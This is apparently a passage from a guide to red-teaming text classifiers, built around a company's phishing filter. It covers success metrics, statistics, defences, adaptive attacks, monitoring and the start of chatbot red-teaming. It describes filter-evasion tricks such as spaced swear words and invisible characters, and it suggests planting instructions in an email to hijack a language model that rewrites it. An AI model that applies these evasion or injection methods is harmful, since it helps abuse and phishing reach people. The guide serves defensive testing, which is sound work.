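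The 11% probably underestimates the valid success rate, because such strict automatic rules also reject changes that people would accept. In Xu and colleagues' study, human annotators judged that 69% of TextFooler's altered film reviews kept their original label. If those reviews were typical, the valid success rate was about 72% × 69%, or 50%, which is well below the original 87% but far above 11%.

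People also mislabel texts that nobody has altered. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey correctly labelled 88.8% of the original reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones, so the attacks lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points. Without the figure for the originals, the attacks would appear to have spoiled 28% of the texts.

The two studies disagree sharply about individual attacks:

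| Attack | Correct label, Dyrmishi and colleagues | Label preserved, Xu and colleagues (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 69% |
| CLARE, which has a language model propose new words | 55.4% | 83% |

The question reviewers were asked may explain part of the difference. Dyrmishi's participants labelled each text without seeing the original, whereas Xu's annotators had to say whether the original label still held. The texts and attack settings also differed. A validity figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports what the reviewers saw and what they had to decide.

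Automatic scores aren't a good substitute for reviewers. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, had people check texts from three kinds of attack and found that only 20% to 31.5% were valid. Automatic scores for similarity, fluency and grammar identified the valid texts inconsistently. The amount of change was a better guide, since lightly altered texts were more often valid, but relying on it would wrongly reject a phishing email that a language model had rewritten completely and well. Researchers still use the less reliable scores. *Q-FAKER* (2025), for example, attacks classifiers for spam and other harmful text, and measures quality by similarity, fluency and added grammatical errors.

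### Does it still serve the attacker?

Most of these checks measure how closely the altered text resembles the original. In 2022 Chen and colleagues argued that this is the wrong measure for a security test, because someone who posts abuse wants to get past the filter and still be abusive, and has no reason to hide the edits. They therefore rank fooling the classifier, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries above making small changes and writing good English.

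One of their examples is an offensive sentence about a toaster. A synonym attack replaced the swear word with "bally" and the nouns with "topographic" and "wassailer", which turned the sentence into nonsense. A person trying to get it past a filter might put a space in the middle of the swear word and add "peace peace peace" at the end. The result looks odd, but readers can still understand it.

Chen and colleagues built an attack called ROCKET from simple tricks of this kind. On a collection of hateful and offensive tweets, it fooled the classifier 72.4% of the time. DeepWordBug, a rival attack that also changes characters, reached 85.4% at the higher of its two settings. But when reviewers scored altered toxic texts from 0 to 2 for how well they kept their harmful meaning, ROCKET averaged 1.98 and DeepWordBug 1.03, so DeepWordBug would probably be less useful to a real abuser despite its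 higher success rate.

Dyrmishi and colleagues take the stricter view that an attack also fails if the text looks unnatural, because readers will suspect it. Their example is awkwardly worded phishing. Chen and colleagues accept that fluent spam gets more responses, but still rank fluency second. Chen and colleagues' approach is better for the phishing filter. A clumsy email will fool fewer employees, but fooling one is enough, so the company should count the email as a successful attack and record separately how believable it is.

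In a test of a phishing filter, reviewers should see each altered email without the original and answer two questions. What is the sender asking the employee to do? If the employee did it, would the sender get the password, money or information they wanted? Two people should answer separately, and a third should settle any disagreements. The tester should also mix in some unaltered phishing emails. If the reviewers say that 10 out of 100 unaltered emails wouldn't work, they are probably also rejecting some altered ones that would.

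Reviewers should answer different questions for other classifiers. For the complaint sorter, they should decide whether a routine complaint is still routine after the rewording. If the reworded complaint reports a gas leak, the label "urgent" is correct.

### The phishing filter's result

Suppose the company tests its filter on 500 recent phishing emails. The attack tool can try up to 20 altered versions of each email, and its only feedback is whether each version was delivered. The figures in this example are invented.

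| Result | Emails | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Caught before the attack | 480 of 500 | 96% |
| Caught at first, then altered and delivered | 240 of 480 | 50% |
| Delivered and still working as phishing | 144 of 480 | 30% |
| Caught, if only working phishing counts as a success | 336 of 500 | 67.2% |

The raw attack success rate is 50%, but 96 of the 240 delivered emails no longer work as phishing. They might have lost their link, for example, or turned into a harmless reminder. The valid attack success rate is therefore 144 / 480, or 30%. The classifier still catches the other 336 of the 500 emails, so its accuracy under attack is 67.2%. The formula from the first section gives the same result (96% × (1 − 0.30) = 67.2%). If the company had used the raw rate, it would have reported an accuracy under attack of 48%.

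The 480 emails are only a sample of the phishing that the company could receive, so the 30% has a margin of error. For a rate p measured on n emails, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.30 and n = 480, the margin is 4 percentage points, so the rate for this attack on similar emails is probably between 26% and 34%.

Apart from this sampling error, the 30% is a lower bound on how many of the emails an attacker could get through. The tool moved on from each of the 96 spoiled emails as soon as one version got past the filter, but it might have found a working version if it had continued. The company can reduce this problem by having a language model check each rewrite before the tool submits it, as the previous section recommends. The filter blocked all 20 versions of each of the other 240 emails, but a different attack or a 21st try might have succeeded.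 However, if the reviewers accepted emails that wouldn't really work, the 30% is too high.

The 30% success rate is far above the pass mark of 4%. If senders alter 247 of the phishing emails that the filter normally catches each day, about 74 extra will reach inboxes, compared with the 10 that the company was willing to tolerate.

### How many emails are enough?

A result close to the pass mark needs more care. Suppose a better filter lets through 12 valid altered emails out of 480, or 2.5%. The 95% range runs from about 1.4% to 4.3%, so the true rate could be above the 4% pass mark. If only 10 get through, the range is about 1.1% to 3.8%, and the filter clearly passes. These ranges use Wilson's method, which works better than the simple formula when few emails get through. The company should decide before the test whether the measured rate or the top of the range has to be below the pass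 mark.

Even if every attack in a test fails, that doesn't prove the success rate is zero. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that 300 independent tries all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So after 300 failures and no successes, the company can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but it can't rule out a rate just under that. The upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of tries, so 75 failures with no successes are enough to rule out a rate above 4%.

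The tries have to be independent. Trying 30 versions of each of ten emails doesn't give 300 independent tries, because a filter that detects the link in an email may block all 30 versions for that reason. Nor are 500 emails independent if they come from only a few phishing campaigns. The limit also applies only to the attack tried. After 300 failures by a synonym attack, the company still doesn't know how well the filter blocks emails rewritten by a language model.

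Small differences between two filters are often due to chance. If attacks succeed on 30% of 480 emails with the old filter and 25% with the new one, the difference is five points. Its margin of error is between five and six points if the two tests are treated as separate samples. The new filter may be better, but the company would need a larger test to be sure.

### Worst case and average case

An attack success rate measures the worst case, whereas a test for accidental errors measures the average. In 2023 Chen and colleagues measured both for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on film reviews with typing errors. They made at least 100 versions of each review at each level of error. RoBERTa labelled 95.3% of the unaltered reviews correctly. At the lightest level, it labelled 90.1% of the versions correctly on average, but it got every version right for only 35.5% of the reviews.

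The worst case depends on how many versions the tester tries, so a test with 1,000 versions would probably give a figure below 35.5%.

Using more information about the classifier didn't always lower the worst-case result. When the program used RoBERTa's scores to choose which words to misspell, 66.3% of reviews survived every version, because the program tried changes in fewer places. A company that wants to find the worst case should therefore try both methods.

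### Single words that flip many labels

Xu and colleagues found that 49% of TextFooler's successful attacks on film reviews changed only one word, as did 66% of CLARE's. Some words worked repeatedly. For example, adding "online" made a classifier label business news as technology.

The researchers defined two measures of this weakness. The first, kappa (κ), belongs to a word. Take all the sentences that the classifier labels correctly, and put the word in place of each word of each sentence in turn. Kappa is the share of sentences whose label changes for at least one position:

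κ(word) = sentences that the word can flip / sentences originally labelled correctly

The second, rho (ρ), belongs to the classifier:

ρ = 1 − the average κ of all the words in its vocabulary

Suppose a tiny phishing filter has a vocabulary of five words, and the tester tries them on four phishing sentences that it catches.

| Word | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
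| agenda | flips | – | flips | – | 0.50 |
| thanks | – | flips | – | – | 0.25 |
| invoice | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| parcel | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| verify | – | – | – | – | 0 |

Three of the 20 word-sentence pairs flip. The five κ values add up to 0.75, so their average is 0.15 and ρ is 0.85.

A real vocabulary has about 30,000 words, and trying them all took Xu and colleagues 197 hours on a graphics processor for news topics and 115 for film reviews. They also wrote a faster method that uses the classifier's internals to estimate which replacements are most likely to flip the label, tests those first, and stops after a run of failures. It misses some flips, so it makes the classifier look slightly more robust than it is.

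For BERT, the full calculation gave a ρ of 0.909 on news and 0.838 on film reviews. In the vocabulary, 95% of words could each flip at least 6.5% of the news items and 12.4% of the reviews. The most powerful 0.1%, about 30 words, could flip as many as 38.7% of the news items and 49.4% of the reviews.

The paper's result is that a few words can each flip a large share of sentences, which is very useful to an attacker. Chandler, in the article cited in the first section, instead describes 0.1% of the vocabulary as causing almost half of all flipped labels. The paper's figures don't support that. On news, the average word flips 9.1% of the items, so even if the top 0.1% of words flipped every item, they would account for only about 1% of all the flips.

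Xu and colleagues' own attack takes the 50 words with the highest κ, tries each in every position of a sentence, and chooses a version that reads well and stays close to the original. Across four datasets and two classifiers, BERT and DistilBERT, it changed the classifier's label for 73% to 94% of correctly labelled sentences. Annotators judged that the original label was still correct for 87% of the altered news items and 93% of the altered film reviews. Counting only those cases as successes suggests success rates against BERT of roughly 72% on news and 87% on reviews. Finding the words requires access to the model's internals, so a phisher would need a leaked word list or a good stand-in model.

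A high ρ can therefore be misleading. BERT had a ρ of about 0.91 on news, but the attack still succeeded on 83% of the items, because an attacker needs only one word that works. In one case, retraining DistilBERT on altered film reviews raised its ρ on the training sentences from 0.856 to 0.998, and the attack still succeeded 73% of the time.

Rho also doesn't take meaning into account, so a change of label counts as a weakness even when the new word justifies it. Even a perfect classifier of film reviews would have a ρ below 1. This is less of a problem for phishing, since changing one word seldom makes a phishing email legitimate. The company shouldn't use ρ as a pass mark, but its data scientists could use a list of the words with the highest κ to decide where to look for faults.

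### Combining everything into one score

BODEGA, the set of misinformation tests that Przybyła and colleagues built, avoids choosing a minimum similarity. It uses the three-part score mentioned earlier:

BODEGA score = label flipped (0 or 1) × similarity in meaning × similarity in spelling

A language model estimates the similarity in meaning. Similarity in spelling is 1 minus the ratio of character edits to the length of the longer text. Changing "confirm" to "check" in the parcel email takes six edits in a text of 58 characters, which gives 0.90. If the similarity in meaning is also 0.90, the email scores 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. The attack's overall score is the average over all the texts, counting failures as 0.

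The score is useful for comparing attacks that make small edits. On partisan news, a paraphrasing attack changed the label of 82% of articles, and the best attack changed 90%. But the paraphrases had so little in common with the originals that the paraphrasing attack scored 0.00, while the best attack scored 0.56.

For phishing, however, the full paraphrase of the parcel email would get a low score because its spelling is so different, although it works just as well for the thief. A high score doesn't guarantee validity either. Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 best-scoring texts from one attack on each of four tasks, 80 in all, and found that 14 had changed the meaning too much. Eight came from the rumour task, where changing a word or two often altered the meaning of a whole thread. The share of failures is probably higher among texts with lower scores. The company could use the score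 to decide which altered emails to review first, but not to replace the review.

A combined score also hides useful details, such as how many queries an attack needs. On propaganda detection, one attack scored 0.49 and TextFooler scored 0.41, but the first used 887 queries per text and TextFooler used 62. BODEGA reports the number of queries separately for this reason.

### Effort, and errors on legitimate mail

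The average number of queries can also mislead, because it depends on whether failed attacks are counted. Suppose an attack succeeds on two emails after three queries each and fails on eight others after 20 queries each. The average is three for the successful attacks alone and 16.6 for all ten. BODEGA averages over all texts, whereas *Q-FAKER* averages over successful attacks only, so readers have to check which average a paper reports.

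A report is clearer if it shows how many emails the attack had got through after each number of tries. In the filter's test, the valid success rate might have been 6% after one try, 17% after five, 25% after ten and 30% after 20. A manager can then see that blocking senders after five suspicious emails could cut the success rate from 30% to 17%. The benefit would be smaller if attackers knew about the limit and chose their first five versions more carefully. For attacks by people, the equivalent measure is the number of minutes taken to find each failure, which Redwood Research used.

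Every result also needs to include the filter's error rate on legitimate mail. Measuring that rate takes a much larger sample than the phishing test does. The company's limit of 333 wrongly quarantined emails a day is about 0.7% of its legitimate mail. At that rate, a sample of 500 legitimate emails would contain only three or four errors, too few to measure the rate reliably. If the company tests 10,000 and finds 64 errors, the rate is 0.64%, or about 314 emails a day. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 240 to 390 a day, so the filter is probably within the limit but might not be.

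Some legitimate emails use harmless formatting tricks, such as hidden layouts for phones. The tester should report errors on these emails separately, because they are a small part of ordinary mail and a filter could block nearly all of them without raising the overall error rate much.

### A one-page report

The person who decides whether to release a filter needs to know whether it passed, what a failure would mean, and how far to trust the test. RobTest, the program that Chen and colleagues released in 2023, produces a longer report with scores for eight kinds of change, from typing errors to added sentences. That helps developers find the weakest area, but it belongs in an appendix. The page for the phishing filter could look like this:

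| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Fails: valid attack success rate of 30%, against a limit of 4% |
| Consequence | About 74 extra phishing emails a day, if senders alter a quarter of them |
| What the team tested | Filter version, threshold and cleaning rules; complete path from mail server to inbox; dates |
| Attacker | Outsider with a rewriting agent, who gets 20 tries per email and learns only whether each one arrives |
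| Phishing caught | 96% before the attack, 67.2% under attack |
| Uncertainty | 26% to 34% for this attack on similar emails; other attacks could do better |
| Validity | 144 of 240 delivered emails still worked as phishing, according to two reviewers and a third for disagreements |
| Effort | 6% success after one try, 17% after five, 30% after 20 |
| Legitimate mail | About 314 quarantined a day, against a limit of 333; range 240 to 390 |
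| Current filter | Its results against a fresh attack with the same budget |
| Not tested | Emails from suppliers' hacked accounts; languages other than English |
| Examples | Two altered emails that got through, with their links removed |
| Recommendation | Whether to release, repair or keep the current filter, and who decides |
| Next test | After any retraining or change of threshold, and by a fixed date |

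The two examples may persuade more people than the percentages do, so the tester should choose typical emails and not the most alarming ones.

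## What should follow a failed test?

The phishing filter in the last section failed its test. It let through 144 emails, an attack success rate of 30% against a limit of 4%. The company should first group these emails by the trick that worked, because each repair stops only some tricks. A better text-cleaning step may be enough if half of the emails contain invisible characters, but it won't help if nearly all of them are fluent rewrites.

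### Cleaning the text

A cleaning step deletes invisible characters, replaces lookalike letters from other alphabets with ordinary ones, and drops words the recipient wouldn't see on screen. It takes very little computation and can make a large difference. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which invisible characters and lookalike letters cut a hate-speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%.

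Careless cleaning of the input can damage legitimate text. A company with Russian customers, for example, can't turn every Cyrillic letter into a Latin one, so it should convert letters only in words that mix the two alphabets. Cleaning also removes evidence of tampering, so the program should count the invisible characters before deleting them and pass the count to the filter.

Spelling correction goes a step further and turns "passw0rd" back into "password". Chai and colleagues point out that it works against misspellings and some rare synonyms, but not against common synonyms or rewritten sentences. A more thorough defence is to have a language model rewrite the text to try to undo any tampering. Chai and colleagues tested this on tweets about news events, which a BERT classifier had to label as rumour or not. The highest success rate among four attacks fell from 75% without a defence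 to 35% with the clean-up. This defence requires a call to a language model for every message, including the 98% of the company's mail that isn't phishing.

### Retraining on adversarial examples

In adversarial training, the company adds altered emails to the training data, labels them as phishing and trains the filter again. The new filter costs no more to run than the old one, but someone has to check the labels. For *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) had five people rate each of 5,581 texts that standard attack programs had altered. Only about half of the texts from sentiment datasets, such as film reviews, kept their original label, compared with 81% of the abusive comments. A film-review classifier trained on unchecked examples would therefore learn from many wrong labels. Similarly, an altered email that no longer asks for anything shouldn't go into the training data as phishing.

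Xu and colleagues also built a defence against their single-word attack, described in the last section. For half of the texts in each training step, a program uses the model's internals to find the one-word replacement most likely to cause a mistake. For the rest, it chooses at random among leaving the text alone, putting in a random word, and putting in a word that is much more common under another label. The last option resembles a phisher adding ordinary business words to an email.

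Xu and colleagues report that the defence cut their own attack's success rate by an average of 30.4 percentage points on BERT and 21.2 on DistilBERT across four datasets. The average rate fell from about 88% to 57% on BERT and from about 86% to 64% on DistilBERT. On news topics, the rate against BERT fell from 82.7% to 33.7%, but on film reviews the defence did not reduce the rate against DistilBERT. Clean accuracy usually changed by less than one point, and the largest loss was 1.3 points.

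Training with random replacements alone reduced the attack success rate on BERT only to 79%, so choosing the words well matters. The defence also helped somewhat against attacks that change several words, lowering the success rates of TextFooler and two similar attacks in 20 of 24 comparisons.

A classifier that an attack fools 57% of the time is still weak. Adversarial training helps most against attacks like those in the training data. In the rumour experiment, ordinary adversarial training lowered the highest attack success rate only from 75% to 63%. The best evidence that it helps against human attackers is Redwood Research's result that retraining roughly doubled the time its contractors needed to find a failure.

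### A comparison of eight defences

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, compared seven published defences with one of their own, TTSO++. They used four models, including BERT, and six datasets covering film reviews, paraphrases and common-sense questions. They attacked the models with TextFooler and, on four of the datasets, with TextBugger, which can also change characters. The table gives their results for RoBERTa on short film reviews.

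| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 7.8% | 31.5% | 1 |
| PGD | 94.3% | 8.8% | 34.2% | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 95.1% | 6.4% | 36.9% | 2.6 |
| TAVAT | 95.2% | 9.2% | 37.4% | 4.2 |
| Flooding-X | 95.0% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 1.2 |
| Label smoothing | 94.3% | 11.6% | 44.8% | 1.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 94.5% | 23.5% | 52.5% | 1.2 |
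| TTSO | 94.7% | 45.6% | 56.8% | 1.1 |
| TTSO++ | 94.8% | 48.9% | 59.9% | 1.1 |

PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT are forms of adversarial training that slightly change the numbers representing a word, which is faster than swapping the word itself. They still made training up to six times slower here and barely helped, perhaps because the changed numbers often don't match any real word. The other defences discourage overconfident predictions. Label smoothing, for example, trains the model towards about 90% certainty instead of 100%.

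TTSO++ had the highest accuracy under attack in every comparison. Its effect on clean accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.2, so improving robustness seems to require little or no loss of accuracy, at least with this method. But TextFooler still overturned about half of RoBERTa's correct predictions on the film reviews.

Both TTSO and TTSO++ work by dividing the model's sum by a number called the temperature during training:

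score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z / temperature))

With a temperature of 10, a sum of 4.6 gives a score of 0.61 instead of 0.99, so training keeps pushing the model to separate the labels further. TTSO++ raises the temperature for texts with uncertain predictions. With two labels, the temperature rises from 10 to at most 10.5, which may be why TTSO++ does only a little better than TTSO.

These results can mislead, because models whose scores are far too extreme can show what Wang and Lin call an "illusion of robustness". If a phishing email scores 0.999999 and still scores 0.999998 after the attacker deletes a key word, TextFooler can barely detect that the word matters, and its search fails. The model is no better at recognising altered phishing, and an attacker who rescales the scores or uses only the labels may still fool it.

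Wang and Lin believe that TTSO and TTSO++ solve this problem. But they ran both attacks with default settings, and both rely on scores. If the finished classifier no longer divides its sums by 10, its scores could even become more extreme than before. TTSO++ takes few enough resources to be worth trying, but a company should repeat the test with rescaled scores and with a label-only attack before it trusts the improvement.

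### Combining models and rewrites

Chai and colleagues base their defence on the attacker's need to keep a text's meaning while altering it. When a text arrives, their system uses a language model to produce several rewrites with the same meaning, then averages the scores of the original and the rewrites. Suppose the reworded parcel email scores 0.46, just below the threshold. Its four rewrites lose the wording that got it past the filter, and they score 0.61, 0.58, 0.55 and 0.60. The average of all five scores is 0.56, so the filter blocks the email.

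The system can also average over several classifiers, since a text that fools one may not fool the others. In the rumour experiment, rewrites alone cut the worst success rate from 75% to 32% with a single BERT classifier. With five classifiers, that rate was 20%.

The researchers then added adversarial training and a small network that learns how much weight to give each score. The three kinds of attack used in training then succeeded 10.6% of the time, and a fourth kind, new to the system, succeeded 13.2% of the time. When the researchers gave rival defences the same five classifiers and similar rewrites, the new attack succeeded 15.1% of the time against the best of them. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the combination, and a company could get much of it from a plain average of the scores.

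Chai and colleagues also prove that the chance of a correct label has a lower limit, which rises with the number of rewrites. The proof assumes that the average score is on the correct side of the threshold and treats the scores as independent. But rewrites of the same email are hardly independent. If a phisher has removed the urgency, threats and sums of money, every faithful rewrite will lack them too, and the filter may pass all the rewrites.

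With four rewrites of each email and five classifiers, the company would need 200,000 rewrites and 1.25 million classifier runs a day. It could avoid most of this computation by using the system only on emails from unknown senders that contain a link or ask for information. The rewriting model also adds a weakness, because a phisher can put a line in the email instructing it to produce a harmless lunch invitation.

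### A guarantee over a number of edits

A better attack can always undermine a defence that only lowers a measured success rate. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the label. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) sets this limit as a number of edits, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces one word. Misspelling a word counts as one edit, however many letters change.

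The method makes many copies of each incoming text and randomly deletes most of the words in each copy. A classifier trained on texts with words deleted in this way labels every copy, and the method assigns the most common label to the original text. Suppose each word has a 90% chance of deletion and a phisher has changed six words. Each copy has a 0.9^6, or 53%, chance of losing all six, in which case the changes can't affect its label. If nearly all the copies of the original email would have been labelled phishing, the changed email will still be labelled phishing.

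For a classifier with two labels, the guarantee depends on v, the share of votes for the winning label:

edits guaranteed = log(1.5 − v) / log(0.9), rounded down

If 80% of the copies vote for a label, that label is guaranteed to withstand three changed words. A 90% vote guarantees it against four, and a 97% vote against six. Even a unanimous vote can't guarantee it against seven, because more than half of the copies would then contain at least one changed word. Deleting more words from each copy raises this limit but gives the classifier less text to work with.

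Huang and colleagues tested the method on spam and ordinary emails averaging 228 words. Clean accuracy fell only from 98.02% to 97.81%, and the median guarantee covered six edits. On film reviews, accuracy fell further, from 93.5% to 88.3%, and the median guarantee covered two edits. Short texts are also a problem, because deleting 90% of the nine-word parcel email leaves about one word.

The program can't try every possible set of deletions, so it estimates the votes from a sample, and each guarantee holds with 95% confidence. For each email, it used 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to calculate the guarantee. At 50,000 emails a day, this would require 250 million runs of the classifier daily. The company could reduce this by calculating guarantees only for its test emails and using far fewer copies for everyday mail.

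A guarantee that covers up to six edits does not apply to seven or more. A phisher who rewrites a whole email makes dozens of edits, and one who adds a block of hidden text may make hundreds. The guarantee also ensures only that the label will stay the same, not that it is correct, so a phishing email that the filter wrongly passes can have a guarantee too. In some tasks a single edit should change the label, but if a guarantee covers "The film is good", the classifier must give the same label to "The film is not good".

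Random deletion also helped against actual attacks. TextFooler cut an undefended spam classifier's accuracy from 97.6% to 36.2%, but it cut the protected classifier's accuracy only from 97.2% to 95.5%. The time limit may explain part of this difference, because the researchers counted an attack as a failure if it took more than ten minutes, and each query to the protected classifier takes longer.

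### Retesting against an attacker who knows the defence

Testing on saved adversarial examples overstates the robustness of almost any retrained model, sometimes by a lot. In *FireBERT*, Mein, Hartman and Morris (2020) retrained BERT on reworded examples from a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. The retrained model scored 80% on adversarial examples that TextFooler had made earlier against a different copy of BERT, but only 32% when TextFooler attacked it directly. The two tests used different texts and scoring, so the size of the gap is uncertain. An undefended model scored 13% under direct attack, which suggests that retraining helped, but far less than the 80% score implies.

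Mein and colleagues also trained another BERT model on the original data, without any defence. It scored 50% on the saved examples, whereas the copy that TextFooler had attacked scored 3%. On film reviews, the new model scored 83% and the attacked copy scored almost zero.

This is also a reason for caution about the 13.2% that Chai and colleagues report for their full system. They made one set of altered texts with the new attack and ran every defence on it, without adapting the attack to each defence.

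An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. The tester should ask how someone who had read the repair plan would get round it, and build that attack:

- Against a cleaning step, try characters and formatting that it doesn't cover.
- Against averaged rewrites, keep only wordings that still score low after a language model has rewritten them, and try planting instructions for the rewriting model.
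- Against a defence that adds randomness, submit each version several times and average the results.
- Against a guarantee of six edits, make at least seven.

The adaptive attacker should keep the query budget set in the threat model. Phishers who don't know about a repair may discover its effects by trial and error, so keeping it secret is a poor reason to skip this test.

### Controls outside the model

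Some of the most effective repairs don't change the model. Blocking senders after five suspicious emails would cut the attack success rate from 30% to 17%, and extra phishing from about 74 emails a day to about 42. Phishers can switch addresses, so the company should also count emails that share a link or nearly the same wording. Such a limit is more useful with a stronger model, because attacks need more queries to succeed. In one of Wang and Lin's tests, TextFooler needed an average of 91 queries against an undefended model and 164 against the same model with TTSO++.

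Hiding scores is easy and has almost no drawbacks. The company should remove them from email headers and returned messages, and shouldn't tell outside senders that it has quarantined their email. These steps slow an attacker down, but one with enough tries can still succeed using the label-only attacks described earlier.

It helps to add a second signal that rewording an email can't change, such as sender reputation, the age of a linked website, or whether the recipient has ever written to the sender. Suppose a check based on such a signal stops 60% of altered emails. If its errors were independent of the model's, the attack's success rate would fall from 30% to 12%. A phisher using a supplier's hacked account would pass most of these checks, so the company still has to measure the combined result. It also has to make sure the check doesn't block legitimate emails from new customers, who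 have no reputation either.

Lowering the decision threshold also makes the filter harder to evade. If the threshold were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the sender of the parcel email would have to lower its sum four times as far, and the reworded version, which scores 0.46, would stay in quarantine. However, the filter would also quarantine more legitimate mail. To limit the disruption, the company could deliver emails that score between 0.3 and 0.5, but add a warning and disable their links.

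Alternatively, people could check the emails in that range. If there were 500 a day and each took 30 seconds, this would take about four hours a day. Checking them would catch attacks that stop as soon as they cross the threshold, as TextFooler does. But altered texts don't always get uncertain scores. In an example from Asthana and colleagues, a classifier labelled "the acting is amateurish" as negative with 63.7% confidence. When an attack deleted the "m" from "amateurish", the classifier labelled the sentence as positive with 91.2% confidence. If people had checked only decisions below 80% confidence, they would have seen the original but not the altered version. The company should therefore also have reviewers check a random sample of confident decisions.

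The last option is to have a person decide instead of the classifier. An employer with 200 CVs a month could have someone read them all in ten hours, at three minutes each, and use the classifier only to suggest an order. The reader should see each CV before its score, or the classifier may in effect still decide. This option is impractical for an email filter that handles 50,000 messages a day, because reading them would take over 400 hours at 30 seconds each.

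### Monitoring for attacks in use

A classifier that passes its test can still meet a new attack the following month. The most useful sign of one is a series of similar emails whose scores fall from one to the next, since an attacker searching for a version that gets past the filter leaves this pattern. The company can group emails by link, attachment and wording, and alert an analyst when a group keeps changing and some of its emails start reaching inboxes. Employees' reports of phishing also help, because they show misses that the filter can't record. If reports rise while the number of blocked emails falls, an attack may be getting through.

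The company could also train a second classifier to recognise tampering. TCAB, the collection from Asthana and colleagues, contains 1.5 million successful attacks for this purpose, along with unaltered texts. Twelve attack programs produced them by altering film reviews, tweets about climate change and abusive comments to fool three models. The researchers' best detectors used features of the text, such as unusual characters and awkward phrasing, and the attacked model's output. On average, they distinguished altered from unaltered texts with 91.7% accuracy and identified the attack program 66.7% of the time.

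On real email, a detector with 91.7% accuracy could still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it is wrong equally often about altered and unaltered emails, and phishers alter 247 of the 50,000 emails a day. It would detect about 226 of them and raise more than 4,100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 19 would be real. Blocking every flagged email would stop far too many unaltered ones, but the daily number of alarms could still be useful. If it usually stays within 200 of its average and suddenly rises by 1,000, an analyst should look at a sample of the flagged emails.

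TCAB has other limits as training data for the company. It contains no email, and none of its attacks uses a language model to rewrite the whole text. Asthana and colleagues expect many attackers to use whatever public tool is most convenient, which was reasonable in 2022, but today that tool may be a chatbot. They designed the collection so that others could add to it, and the company's own test log is an obvious addition. The detector also needs plenty of marketing emails with harmless hidden text, or it will learn to flag them too.

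### Accepting the risk in writing

Suppose the company cleans up characters, retrains the filter and limits senders to five suspicious emails. In a new adaptive test, the attack success rate is 7%, or about 17 extra phishing emails a day, which is still above the 4% limit. At the invented cost used earlier, which works out at $20 per extra email, these would cost about $124,000 a year. A full-time reviewer who caught half of them would save $62,000 a year but might cost $90,000. If the company has no better option, it should release the filter and accept the remaining risk, especially if the old filter does worse against the same attack.

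If the company accepts the risk, it should do so in writing. The record should give the measured rate and its margin of error, the assumed share of altered emails, the expected loss, and the repairs that the company considered and why it rejected them. It should also name the person who accepts the risk, who must have authority over the budget and be accountable for the losses. A data scientist usually has neither that authority nor that accountability. The acceptance should expire after, say, six months, or sooner if the model changes, the filter gets a new use or the number of successful phishing attacks exceeds an agreed limit.

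It can be right to accept the risk without repairing the classifier, for example when the expected loss from a complaint sorter is smaller than the cost of fixing it. Accepting the risk is harder to justify when the loss falls on people who never agreed to it, such as job applicants whose CVs an employer screens. Signing off on a risk doesn't remove a legal duty, and a company can't know what risk it is accepting unless it has tested the classifier.

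### If no complete fix exists, why test?

Testing can be worthwhile even if it leads only to a partial fix, despite the objection that attackers will always find another way in. No defence described here stops every attack, and Huang and colleagues note that later attacks routinely break new defences. But a company that cuts extra phishing from 74 emails a day to 17 saves about $416,000 a year at the same invented cost per email, even though the filter still misses some attacks.

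Some failures do have complete fixes. If the filter reads hidden text that employees can't see, or returned emails reveal its scores, an engineer can correct that fault for good. A test is often the only way to find it. The company can also use test results to decide where to spend its money. Without them, it might pay for a certified defence against a few word changes when most of the emails that get through are complete rewrites.

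The argument that improvements don't last is stronger. Phishers may learn to beat a retrained filter within months, and the company will have to test and repair it again. Testing is therefore a running cost, like updating the filter for new kinds of phishing, and the company should compare the annual cost of testing with the losses it prevents each year. If nobody has the authority or the money to change anything after a failure, the objection is correct, and the company should arrange both before it pays for a test.

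## How does red-teaming a classifier differ from red-teaming a generative model?

The company with the phishing filter also runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions. The chatbot is a generative model, which writes free text instead of choosing a label. Red-teaming it means trying to make it write something it shouldn't, such as an insult, another customer's address or a promise of a refund the company doesn't owe.

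Rando, Zhang and colleagues at Anthropic and ETH Zurich argue in *Position* (2026) that red-teaming a generative model is much harder than attacking a classifier. They think researchers have moved from simple problems, which remain unsolved, to ones that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. But their comparison relies mostly on image classifiers, and parts of it are less true of text.

### What counts as a failure?

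A tester who attacks the phishing filter knows each email's correct label in advance, so a program can count the failures, which are phishing emails labelled "legitimate". A chatbot prompt has no single right reply. Rando and colleagues point out that developers want these models to be helpful and harmless, which are abstract qualities, so whether an attack has succeeded is partly a matter of opinion.

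Researchers often start testing generative models without settling what counts as a successful attack. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition or left the decision to the program that scored the replies. In one example, a model asked for fake news writes a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that the story is false. A program that only looks for refusals counts this as a successful attack, but a person might consider it a harmless joke.

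Some classifiers have the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues give hate speech and stereotyping as examples of disputed concepts. If moderators disagree about whether an altered post is hate speech, the tester can't tell whether the classifier got it wrong.

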